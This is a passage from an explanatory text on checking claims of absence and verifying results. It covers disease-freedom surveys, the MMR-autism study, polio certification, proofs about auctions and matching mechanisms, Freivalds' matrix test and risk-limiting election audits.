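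The upper limit is a good guide to how high the death rate could be but a poor estimate of the actual rate, so using it to be cautious can also backfire. Suppose the older operation kills 0.6 percent of patients. A hospital that assumes 1 percent for the new operation will keep the old one, even though both of the earlier estimates favour switching.

### Showing that a population is free of a disease

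Veterinary authorities often have to show trading partners that their herds are free of a disease. They can't show from a sample that prevalence is exactly zero, so they choose a design prevalence, the lowest level that the survey should reliably detect.

In *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR*, Stevenson and Sergeant work through a survey for brucellosis, a bacterial disease of cattle. The design prevalence is 5 percent of herds, and the test detects 90 percent of infected herds (its sensitivity). At that prevalence, a randomly chosen herd tests positive with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The chance that *n* herds all test negative is 0.955ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at 66 herds, compared with 59 for a perfect test.

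False positives raise the required sample size much more. Suppose the test wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy herds (a specificity of 98 percent). A positive result no longer shows that the disease is present, so the survey needs a threshold for how many positives to tolerate. In a population of 5,000 herds, the required sample rises to 221, with a threshold of eight positives. On average, 221 tests will produce four or five false positives if there is no disease and about 14 positives at 5 percent prevalence, and the sample has to be large enough to distinguish the two cases. Authorities can sometimes save work by retesting the positive herds with a more accurate test.

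| What the survey has to detect | Test | Herds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of herds infected | perfect | 59 |
| 5 percent | sensitivity 90 percent, no false positives | 66 |
| 5 percent | sensitivity 90 percent, 2 percent false positives | 221 |
| 10 percent | sensitivity 90 percent, 2 percent false positives | 82 |

These figures treat the test's error rates as known. Green points out in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* that these rates are themselves estimates, and that allowing for their uncertainty will probably increase the required sample size.

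Detecting a rare disease takes far more work. To detect infection in 0.5 percent of 20,000 herds, when only 5 percent of the animals in an infected herd may carry it, Stevenson and Sergeant's method requires testing 66 animals from each of 656 herds, or about 43,000 tests. They note that even if all the results were negative, this would show only that prevalence is below the chosen level. Proving that the disease is absent would require testing every animal with a perfect test.

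### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The 66 negative tests in the brucellosis survey are a good reason to think the disease is rare or absent. Absence of evidence can therefore be evidence of absence, despite the common saying. The philosopher Elliott Sober analyses such cases with the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

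If the disease is absent and the test has no false positives, all 66 tests will be negative. At 5 percent prevalence, the probability of 66 negatives is 4.8 percent. The result therefore favours absence over 5 percent prevalence by a factor of about 21.

Sober's main example is fossils. Suppose the chance of finding a fossil intermediate between two living species is 1 in 1,000 if they share an ancestor and 1 in 100,000 if they don't. Finding the fossil then favours common ancestry by a factor of 100. Failing to find it favours separate ancestry by a factor of only about 1.001, because the search would probably have failed either way. So if finding something would be evidence for a hypothesis, failing to find it is always evidence against that hypothesis, but the evidence may be negligible. Anyone who reports an unsuccessful search should therefore also report how likely it was to succeed,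 though for fossils nobody knows that figure precisely.

As with any imperfect check, the probability of the conclusion also depends on its probability beforehand. If the only alternatives are no disease and 5 percent prevalence, 66 negative results raise a 50 percent probability of absence to 95 percent, but a 10 percent probability to only about 70 percent.

### Equivalence tests

Researchers often treat "no significant effect" as if it meant "no effect". Suppose an evaluation of the training programme estimates that earnings rose by 1 percent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The estimate is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.9 to 4.9 percent, so the study does not rule out a useful effect.

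An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter. The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 percent in either direction. They then run two tests at the 5 percent level, one to try to reject a fall of 2 percent or more, and the other a rise of 2 percent or more. If they can reject both, they conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This amounts to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

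In the example that interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3 percent, so the study fails the equivalence test too and is inconclusive. With 25 times as many participants, the standard error would drop to 0.4 points. The same estimate of 1 percent would then have a 90 percent interval from about 0.3 to 1.7 percent, and the study would pass. The estimate would also be statistically significant, so the conclusion would be that the programme has a real effect that is too small to matter.

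The test is useful only if the margin is well chosen. A researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can always make it wide enough for the test to pass, and the choice is a judgement about what matters, which the data can't check. Halving the margin also takes about four times as many participants, whereas halving the limit in the rule of three takes only twice as many trials.

### Measles vaccination and autism in Denmark

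The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism is a claim of absence. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) tested it by linking national registers of vaccinations and diagnoses for 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. After adjusting for age, birth year, sex, other vaccines and known risk factors, the study estimated a hazard ratio of 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), meaning that vaccinated children were diagnosed at a 7 percent lower rate than unvaccinated children.

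The interval includes 1, so the result is not statistically significant. The upper end of the interval is more informative, since it shows that a relative increase of more than 2 percent would be hard to reconcile with these data. About 1 percent of the children had a diagnosis, so a 2 percent increase would be roughly 20 extra diagnoses per 100,000 children over the average follow-up of 7.6 years.

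A study with a hundredth as many children would have had about 65 diagnoses. With the same estimate of 0.93, its confidence interval would have run from about 0.4 to 2.3. It too would have found "no significant effect", but without ruling out that the vaccine more than doubled the risk.

A narrow interval for the whole population doesn't rule out an effect in a small group. If the vaccine doubled the risk for 1 percent of children, and those children otherwise had an average risk, the overall rate would rise by only 1 percent. This is why Hviid and colleagues also looked separately at children with autistic siblings, children with other risk factors, and particular periods after vaccination. They consistently found no increase. No study can test every group, and intervals get wider as groups get smaller, but someone who suspects an effect in a particular group can ask for that group to be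 tested.

The study is also limited because the researchers did not review individual medical charts, and because parents who refuse the vaccine may differ from other parents in ways the registers don't record. Even so, the study is strong evidence against any increase large enough to show up in the population. It was feasible because Denmark had already recorded the vaccinations and diagnoses for other purposes. Recruiting and following 657,461 children from scratch would have cost far more.

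### Certifying a region as free of polio

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) has to decide when a region has no wild poliovirus. According to GPEI's *Polio Certification*, a region qualifies only when all its countries have shown at least three consecutive years without transmission, under surveillance that meets a set standard. Laboratories that hold the virus must also have contained it. A commission certified the African Region, which has 47 countries, on 25 August 2020, after four years without a case. GPEI (2020) reported that this left only one of the world's six health regions uncertified.

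The long wait is necessary because most infections go unnoticed. Only about 1 in 200 causes paralysis. By the rule of three, there is about a 5 percent chance that 600 infections will produce no paralysed child. If health workers find only 80 percent of paralysed children, it takes 750 infections to make the chance of finding none that low. A virus that keeps spreading for three years will usually have infected many more people than that, so three years without a case is strong evidence that it has stopped spreading.

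This reasoning works only if a case anywhere has a reasonable chance of being reported to the authorities. A district that health workers can't enter will report no cases whether or not the virus is there, so in Sober's terms the lack of reports favours neither hypothesis. The surveillance standard therefore requires health workers to find at least one child a year paralysed for other reasons for every 100,000 children under 15. If a district reports no paralysis of any kind, people are probably not looking for it there.

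Better detection can shorten the wait. Infected people shed the virus even if they are not paralysed, so testing sewage can reveal infections that doctors never see. GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* reports that the global certification commission now recommends a flexible approach instead of the fixed three years, because of sewage testing and advances in genetic analysis.

Certification covers only the wild virus, so outbreaks of strains descended from the live vaccine don't invalidate it. Certification can also go out of date. In 2020 the wild virus was still spreading in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and one infected traveller could have carried it back to Africa. The certified countries therefore have to keep looking for the disease.

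## Market and mechanism designs whose properties can be checked

Auction designers often claim that no bidder can gain by lying about what an item is worth to them. This is a claim of absence, like the claim that a region has no polio, and it covers every possible bid. But it is about written rules, so a checker can see everything that makes it true or false, and a single proof can settle every case.

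A mechanism, such as an auction or a school assignment system, is a set of rules that turns people's reports or bids into an outcome. It is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is budget-balanced if the money it collects covers the money it pays out. A matching, such as an assignment of young doctors to hospitals, is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. Checking budget balance in a finished auction takes one subtraction, while checking the other two properties takes more work.

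### Why truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Roughgarden (2018) notes in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that bidding the most you are willing to pay is always at least as good as any other bid. The proof is short. Suppose a painting is worth 100 dollars to Maria. Of the other bids, only the highest matters to her.

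1. The highest other bid is 80. By bidding 100, Maria wins, pays 80 and gains 20. Any other bid above 80 has the same result, and any bid below 80 loses her the painting and the gain.
2. The highest other bid is 120. By bidding 100, Maria loses the auction and gains nothing. Any other bid below 120 also loses, and with a bid above 120 she wins but pays 20 more than the painting is worth to her.
3. The highest other bid is exactly 100. Maria gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

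The same argument works if we replace 80 with any number below 100 and 120 with any number above 100, so these cases cover every auction of this kind. If the winner paid their own bid instead (a first-price auction), one example would refute strategyproofness. When the highest other bid is 80 dollars, Maria gains nothing by bidding her true value of 100 but gains 19 dollars by bidding 81.

### Stable matchings

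In the United States, medical students and hospital training programmes rank each other, and a computer matches them. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, meaning a student and a programme that would both rather have each other than what they were assigned. Checking every pair of student and programme settles whether a matching is stable, and the check can stop early if it finds a blocking pair, since one is enough to show instability. In 2023, the match offered 37,425 first-year positions in 5,487 programmes, according to *Natural interviewing equilibria in matching settings*. With one student per position, that is about 205 million pairs, which a computer can check in seconds.

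Finding a stable matching is also fast. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1962:

1. Each student applies to their favourite programme.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next programme on their list, and the programmes choose again. This goes on until there are no new applications.

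No student applies to the same programme twice, so there are never more applications than student-programme pairs. The matching is stable because a student who prefers another programme to their own has already applied there, and that programme filled its places with students it ranked higher. Finding a stable matching therefore takes about as much work as checking one.

But when couples apply together, there may be no stable matching. Suppose North Hospital and South Hospital have one place each. Ann and Ben, a couple, will accept places only if Ann goes to North and Ben goes to South. Carla prefers North to South. North prefers Ann to Carla, and South prefers Carla to Ben. Every possible matching is then unstable. If Ann and Ben get their places, Carla and South would rather have each other. If Carla goes to North, North would rather have Ann, and South has a free place for Ben. If Carla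 goes to South, she and North, which is empty, would rather have each other. If nobody gets a place, Carla and either hospital would prefer a match.

Ronn proved in 1990 that deciding whether a stable matching with couples exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Checking a proposed matching is still easy. The checker also has to test pairs of programmes for each couple, but even a match the size of the American one has only about 30 million such pairs.

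### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose a taxpayer owes $10,000 and can pay it or hide the income. An audit costs the tax authority $4,000, and if it finds hidden income, the taxpayer pays the tax plus a $30,000 fine. Someone proposes an equilibrium in which the authority audits 25 percent of the time and the taxpayer hides the income 10 percent of the time.

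A checker can test the proposal by comparing each player's average payoff from each option. Hiding the income saves the taxpayer 10 with probability 75 percent and costs 30 with probability 25 percent, which averages to zero, the same as paying. Auditing earns the authority 26 (the fine minus the cost of the audit) with probability 10 percent and otherwise loses 4, an average loss of 1. Not auditing loses 10 with probability 10 percent, also an average loss of 1. Neither player can do better by switching, so the proposal is an equilibrium. Mixtures need no separate test, because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its options. Even if each player had 1,000 options, the checker would need to calculate only 2,000 averages.

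This check shows that the conclusion follows from the stated payoffs, but not that the payoffs are right. Real taxpayers may also care about their reputation, for example.

Finding an equilibrium seems to be much harder. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds one quickly when one player's gain is always the other's loss. For two-player games in general, the problem is PPAD-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as the following search. A building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms joined by one-way corridors, and each room has at most one corridor in and at most one out. A visitor starts in a room with a way out but no way in. The path can't return to an earlier room, because that room would need an extra corridor in, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find a room where a path ends, or a second room where one begins. The visitor can recognise such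 a room by looking at its corridors, but the path from the start may run through most of the building.

PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into finding such a room. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for finding equilibria would also quickly find such a room in any building of this kind, though not necessarily the one where the visitor's own path ends. Roughgarden explains that researchers needed a special class because every finite game has an equilibrium. The answer is never "none exists", so the problem can't be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP.

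*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of a trading card game, relies on equilibria being easier to check than to find. A Python program proposes equilibria, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, certifies them using exact fractions for the win rates. An error in the Python program can waste time but can't cause Lean to certify a false equilibrium. Lean doesn't check the win rates themselves.

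### Finding channels for television stations

In its "incentive auction" of 2016–17, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought licences from television stations and sold the spectrum to mobile internet companies. It could move stations that kept their licences to another channel, but nearby stations interfere with each other on the same or neighbouring channels. The FCC therefore had to search repeatedly for workable channel assignments, which was a hard problem. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes the software used for this search.

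The FCC's auction offered each station a high price for its licence and lowered the price step by step. Before each cut, software looked for a channel assignment with room for that station in case it refused the lower price. If the software found none, the price stayed the same. Finding an assignment is NP-complete, and a single auction could require tens of thousands of searches. But a computer can check a proposed assignment by going once through a list of forbidden combinations, such as one station on channel 20 while another is on channel 21. The FCC's data listed 2,575,466 of these combinations for 2,990 American and Canadian stations.

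Newman and colleagues tested the software on 10,000 of the harder problems from simulated auctions, with a limit of one minute each. It found an assignment for 9,482, proved that none existed for 121 and ran out of time on 397. The best off-the-shelf solver they tried finished about 80 percent.

The auction treated a search that ran out of time as if no assignment existed. When an assignment did exist, a price stopped falling too early, which could cost the government money but couldn't leave a station without a channel. In national simulations, a very simple search method solved 98 percent of the problems, most of which were easy, compared with 99.9 percent for the FCC's software. But with the simple method, the government paid stations about three and a half times as much, an extra 5.1 billion dollars on average.

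A workable assignment may not be the best one. In a simulation of 218 stations around New York, the researchers could calculate the best possible outcome, and the auction destroyed about 5 percent more broadcasting value than that outcome would have. For the whole country, they couldn't calculate the best outcome even with several days of computing.

The rules also ensured budget balance by having the FCC reduce the amount of spectrum it tried to clear until sales covered the cost of buying out and moving stations. Buyers paid 19.8 billion dollars, and the stations that gave up their licences received 10.05 billion. The forbidden combinations of stations came from a physical simulation of their signals, so conclusions about whether stations would interfere also depended on a model.

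### How many ways there are to misreport

A brute-force check of strategyproofness has to compare truthful bidding with every possible lie, for every combination of true values. With 3 bidders and 10 possible values, there are 10³ = 1,000 combinations. In each one, every bidder has 9 false values to try, which makes 1,000 × 3 × 9 = 27,000 comparisons. With 10 bidders, there are 10¹⁰ × 10 × 9, or 900 billion.

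A single profitable lie refutes the claim that a rule is strategyproof, as Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, showed for a rule that Meir published in 2019. Suppose a council wants to put a clinic on a circular road 8 kilometres long, and three residents each want it close to home. Meir's rule picks one of the three reported homes at random, with probability proportional to the home's weight. A home's weight is the squared length of the stretch of road that joins the other two homes without passing this one, or 4 if the square is less than 4.

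The residents live at kilometres 0, 3 and 4. The first can tell the truth or claim to live at kilometre 1:

| First resident reports | Weights of the three homes | First resident's expected distance to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 4, 16, 9 | (4×0 + 16×3 + 9×4) / 29 = 2.90 km |
| 1 (false) | 4, 25, 4 | (4×1 + 25×3 + 4×4) / 33 = 2.88 km |

The lie brings the clinic about 18 metres closer on average, so the rule is not strategyproof, contrary to the claim in Meir's paper. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator in a few minutes.

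Confirming that an auction is strategyproof takes a proof, which theory can shorten. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) relies on Roger Myerson's result that a rule for awarding a single item can be part of a strategyproof auction exactly when it is monotone. A rule is monotone if a winner who had bid more would still have won. The winner then pays the lowest bid that would have won. With 3 bidders and 10 possible values for each, testing monotonicity takes 2,700 comparisons instead of the 27,000 needed to test strategyproofness directly, but with 10 bidders it still takes 90 billion.

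Two properties of the same mechanism can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) presents a lottery for sharing out things that can't be divided, such as inherited furniture. With three heirs, each nominates two items. An heir's chance of getting an item is 1/3, plus 1/3 if they nominate it, minus 1/6 for each other heir who does. Suppose one heir values the piano at 60, the clock at 30 and everything else at less. Nominating the piano and the clock adds (60 + 30)/3 = 30 to this heir's expected value, and any other pair adds less. The other heirs' nominations reduce the total by an amount this heir can't affect. Each heir therefore does best on average by reporting honestly, and the proof fits in a paragraph.

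Ma and colleagues also guarantee each heir at least a sixth of the heir's maximin share, however the draw turns out. The maximin share is the value of the worst pile if the heir divides everything into three piles as evenly as possible. The proof of this guarantee takes many pages and several cases.

### Mechanisms designed by computers

In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for the best mechanism for a particular setting. If there are finitely many possible reports and outcomes, the computer solves for the probability of each outcome given each combination of reports. The requirement that no participant gain by lying is then a set of linear inequalities, one for each comparison between the truth and a lie, and linear programming finds the best mechanism that satisfies them.

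Linear programming also provides a certificate that nothing better exists. Suppose *x* + 2*y* can't exceed 4 and 2*x* + *y* can't exceed 5. Adding the two gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 9, so *x* + *y* can't exceed 3. The certificate is the list of weights used to add up the inequalities (here 1/3 and 1/3), and checking it only requires doing the addition. In this setting, a computer can check such a certificate for the claim that no strategyproof mechanism can do better than a given one. But the method needs an inequality for every comparison, so it can't handle even 10 bidders with 10 values each.

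Researchers then turned to neural networks. In 2019, Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet, which represents an auction as a network and trains it to raise revenue while penalising profitable lies. The resulting auctions are only approximately strategyproof, a problem later work tried to fix. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) applied neural network verification techniques, with adaptations, to RegretNet. *GemNet* (2024) offers each bidder a menu of options and adjusts the prices after training, which makes the auction exactly strategyproof.

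Guo and colleagues use networks small enough to verify exactly. They train a network to award a single item, then use an optimisation program to search all possible bids for a violation of monotonicity. If it finds one, they can train the network further on those bids. If that fails, a repair step raises the price offered to the winner until no violations remain. On one set of test distributions, the auctions earned on average 0.26 percent less than an upper limit that strategyproof auctions may not be able to reach. The best alternative, a fully strategyproof version of RegretNet, earned 2.7 percent less than the limit.

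Language models can also propose mechanisms. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a model to write and improve rules for placing several facilities, scoring each rule on a set of sample problems. These scores can expose a bad rule, but they can't show that a rule works in every case.

Rogowski and Dziubiński combined this kind of search with exact checking. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, ran more than 100 experiments to find rules for problems like the clinic on the circular road. Separate programs then checked the results with exact arithmetic. The checker for new rules divides the possible locations into pieces small enough that the loss from lying follows a quadratic formula on each, then tests whether the loss is ever negative. Each check of a rule had to finish within 12 hours.

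For three residents on a circular road, the researchers certified a strategyproof rule under which the total distance to the clinic is never more than 10.75 percent above the minimum. The best earlier guarantee that held up was 25 percent. They also certified that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than about 5.9 percent. Readers can accept these results without trusting or even seeing Claude's reasoning, and the researchers did not publish the search procedures. The results depend on the mathematics behind the checkers being right and the checkers being free of bugs. AI models had a large part in writing the checkers too.

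In a separate numerical study, the researchers found a rule that appears to stay within 7.23 percent of the minimum. It took 24.5 hours to construct and 3.8 hours to check. The check used rounded arithmetic, so it is good evidence but not a proof.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Proofs about mechanisms can also contain mistakes, and AI has made it much cheaper to have a computer check them. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describes a library of 20 papers on economics and computation, including Gale and Shapley's, that AI models have translated into Lean. The library has nearly a million lines. Translating one paper takes about a week of a $200 monthly subscription, or roughly $50.

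People don't have to read the proofs, but someone has to check that the Lean version of each theorem means the same thing as the paper's version. According to Garg, this is where errors are most common. Suppose "no bidder gains by misreporting" is mistranslated as "no bidder gains by bidding more than their true value". Lean would correctly accept a proof that a first-price auction has this property, because overbidding never helps in that auction. But the auction isn't strategyproof, because underbidding can help. The library keeps each paper's definitions and theorems in one short file so that a person can compare them with the original, but that person has to be able to read Lean.

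### Sellers who don't follow the rules

The proof about Maria assumes that the seller charges the second-highest bid. If she bids 100 and the next bid is 80, the seller can claim that someone else bid 99 and charge her 99. Maria sees only her own bid and the price, so she can't detect the lie. If she expects the seller to do this, bidding 100 is no longer her best choice. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) repeats the story of an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted taking advantage of an elderly customer's high mail bids.

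Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the seller has no reason to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises their main result, that no sealed-bid auction of a single item can be strategyproof, credible and as profitable as possible at once. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what they bid, but it isn't strategyproof. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, can have all three properties, but bidders must take part in several rounds.

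A credible auction protects against only certain kinds of cheating. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers a seller who makes a secret deal with one bidder before the auction. First-price auctions can be vulnerable to this even when the seller must make public announcements, while an ascending auction with well-chosen minimum prices is not. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) studies sellers who place fake bids. Auction software also needs to be verified. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, reports that the FCC hired it to check the incentive auction's bidding algorithms and optimisation models.

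### Participants who misreport anyway

*The problem of organ transplantation based on three-sided stable matching* restates the theorem that no mechanism can both always produce a stable matching and make reporting preferences honestly the best strategy for everyone. In Gale and Shapley's method, honesty is best for the students who apply, but a hospital can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking.

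Students don't always report honestly either. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, surveyed third-year students at one American medical school, and 140 of 175 answered. Of these, 88 (63 percent) said their view of their own competitiveness would have at least a moderate influence on their ranking. It shouldn't, because a student who ranks an unlikely programme first loses nothing if it rejects them. The survey used hypothetical situations and covered only one school, so the figure for real rankings may be quite different.

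Bad advice may be one cause. Guillen, Kesten and colleagues (2022) found in *A field evaluation of a matching mechanism* that university applicants in New South Wales often receive confusing and misleading advice about how to rank degrees. Their experiment, with 832 observations, copied the state's admissions process in a setting where honest ranking was optimal and varied the advice participants received.

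Misreporting also weakens the check for stability. Suppose a student's favourite programme is City Hospital, but she leaves it off her list because she expects a rejection. If City would have taken her, the two are a blocking pair, but a checker who has only the submitted lists will not find it.

### Good properties and good outcomes

A strategyproof mechanism can still be a bad one. If a council always puts the clinic next to the town hall, its rule is strategyproof because residents' reports don't affect the location. Always putting the clinic at the first resident's home is also strategyproof. But if the other nine residents live together at the far end of the road, total travel is nine times what it would be with the clinic at their end.

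A property that holds for each part of a system may fail for the whole. In 1990 New Zealand sold ten nearly identical television licences in ten simultaneous second-price auctions. Each auction would have been strategyproof by itself. But a company that wanted only one licence had to guess which to bid on, or bid on several and risk winning too many. Roughgarden reports that the sale raised $36 million, compared with a projected $250 million. For one licence, the highest bid was $100,000 and the second-highest, which set the price, was $6.

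Whether a new design leaves people better off also depends on what would have happened under the old one. That is a causal question, as it is for the job-training programme, and it can't be answered with a proof about the rules.

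## Checking counts and totals by random sampling

A proof about an election's rules can't show how many votes a candidate received. Repeating a count to check it takes about as much work as the first count. Checking a random sample can take far less, if the checker accepts a small, known chance of missing an error.

### Freivalds' test

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds invented a random test for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first by the matching numbers in a column of the second and adding the results. If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry of the product is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

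Suppose someone claims that the product is *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The checker does the following:

1. Flip a coin for each column, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Say the result is (1, 1).
2. Multiply *B* by this list, which gives 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15.
3. Multiply *A* by the result, which gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93.
4. Multiply *C* by the original list, which gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 51 = 94.

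Since 93 and 94 differ, *C* is wrong. The flips (0, 1) would also have exposed the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) would not, so one round catches it half the time. Any wrong matrix fails a round at least half the time, because flipping the coin for a column with an error changes the two totals in the row containing the error by different amounts. Whatever the other coins show, those totals can agree for at most one side of that coin. A wrong matrix therefore passes all 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts, and a correct one always passes.

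The test saves no multiplications on 2 by 2 matrices, but for two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take at most about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product in the obvious way.

### What an election audit tests

Paper ballots can't be combined like this, so election auditors look at some of them individually. In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand.

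Auditors test the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win, and they stop early only if the sample would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) defines the risk limit as the largest probability that the audit fails to detect and correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5 percent, a wrong outcome has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects it. Stark (2023) adds the condition that the audit never changes a correct outcome. If the reported winner really won, an unlucky sample can therefore only create extra work.

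The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, not the chance that a confirmed winner actually lost. If 1 in 100 reported outcomes were wrong, audits with a 5 percent limit would leave at most about 1 in 2,000 wrong.

### Comparing ballots with their machine records

Some voting systems save a record of each ballot that auditors can match to the paper. The auditors draw records at random and compare each one with its paper ballot.

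Suppose the machines report 55,000 votes for Ruiz and 45,000 for Park, a margin of 10,000 votes, or 10 percent. A wrong record can inflate the margin by at most two votes, by recording a ballot for Park as a vote for Ruiz. If Ruiz didn't win, the errors must add up to at least 10,000 votes, so at least 5,000 records, or 5 percent, are wrong. Each randomly drawn record then has at most a 95 percent chance of matching its ballot, and the chance of 59 matches in a row is below 5 percent. The same calculation gave 59 herds for the brucellosis survey with a perfect test.

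For a margin *μ* and a risk limit *α*, at least a share *μ*/2 of the records must be wrong, so the auditors need (1 − *μ*/2)ⁿ ≤ *α*, or roughly *n* = 2 ln(1/*α*)/*μ*. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives a stopping rule that multiplies this by a safety factor *γ*, usually 1.03905. With no discrepancies, the rule is

*n* = 2*γ* ln(1/*α*)/*μ*

At a 5 percent risk limit, the numerator is 6.23, so an audit needs to check about 62 ballots when the margin is 10 percent and about 620 when it is 1 percent.

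Without the safety factor, a single record that inflated the margin by two votes would force a full hand count. If the auditors use the factor and the margin is 10 percent, each such record instead adds about 68 ballots to the sample, and each record that inflated the margin by one vote adds about 14. The auditors have to choose the factor before they look at any ballots.

### Polling ballots without records

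If there are no records to match, the auditors can still draw ballots and check the votes on them. One method, called BRAVO, works like a series of bets. The auditors start with an imaginary dollar. Before each draw, they bet 10 percent (the reported margin) of their money that the ballot is for Ruiz. If it is, they multiply their money by 1.1. If the ballot is for Park, they multiply it by 0.9. They stop when they reach 20 dollars.

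If the race was a tie, these bets are fair, and fair bets give at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20. If Ruiz lost, the odds are worse, so the risk is at most 5 percent in either case.

If Ruiz did win by a margin *m*, the money grows at an average compound rate of about *m*²/2 per ballot. At a margin of 10 percent, the rate is about half a percent, so growing from 1 dollar to 20 takes about 600 ballots. The general formula for the number of ballots, which *DiffSum* (2015) gives as the estimate for BRAVO, is 2 ln(1/*α*)/*m*².

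| Margin | Ballots to compare with records | Ballots to poll |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 62 | 600 |
| 1 percent | 620 | 60,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 6,200 | 6 million |

Polling needs more ballots because each one is weak evidence. Even when the count is perfect, 45 percent of the ballots are for Park, whereas a correct record always matches its ballot. With a margin of *m*, Ruiz's lead in a poll of *n* ballots should be about *m* × *n*, while chance moves it by about √*n*, so a margin one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many ballots. Rivest (2017) based the stopping rule in *ClipAudit* on this, ending the audit once the lead in the sample exceeds a fixed multiple of the square root of the sample size.

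### Why the size of the electorate barely matters

Neither formula contains the number of voters, because the chance that a random ballot has a wrong record depends only on the share of records that are wrong. Similarly, one spoonful is enough to taste a well-stirred pot of soup, whatever its size.

Colorado's plans for its 2024 presidential primary show that the number of ballots an audit needs depends more on the margin than on the number of ballots cast. The Colorado Secretary of State estimated that, at a 3 percent risk limit, the statewide audit, with a margin of 17.87 percent, would need 41 of 1,361,999 ballots. Mesa County, with a margin of 18.08 percent, would need 40 of 49,164. Cheyenne County would need 240 of 659. The leading candidate in the contest audited there was ahead by 31 votes to 11, but that 20-vote lead was only 3 percent of the 659 ballots, which included both parties'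 ballots.

Sampling no longer reduces the work when a race is very close. With a margin of 0.1 percent and no matching records, a state with 2 million voters might as well count every ballot.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Georgia's largest audit so far, finished on 18 November 2026, confirmed the results of 20 contests at a 5 percent risk limit. According to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), officials hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. They made 1,539,171 comparisons, each of one ballot for one contest, and 99.98 percent matched.

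A million ballots is far more than one would expect from the table, mainly because Georgia draws whole batches and compares their totals. A batch of 1,750 ballots is only one random draw, but officials have to count all 1,750. In Georgia's 2022 audit, they counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark calculated that a method he had developed for sampling single cards would have needed about 1,300. Batches are simpler to handle, though, because nobody has to find one particular sheet in a warehouse. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an early audit that cost 35 cents per ballot, which would come to $350,000 for a million ballots.

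Colorado has audited every statewide election since 2017. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025) reports that none of these audits has found a discrepancy caused by a malfunctioning voting system. The *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists ambiguous marks among the likely causes of discrepancies. It also lists mistakes by auditors, such as pulling the wrong ballot or typing in the wrong vote, which can make an audit longer.

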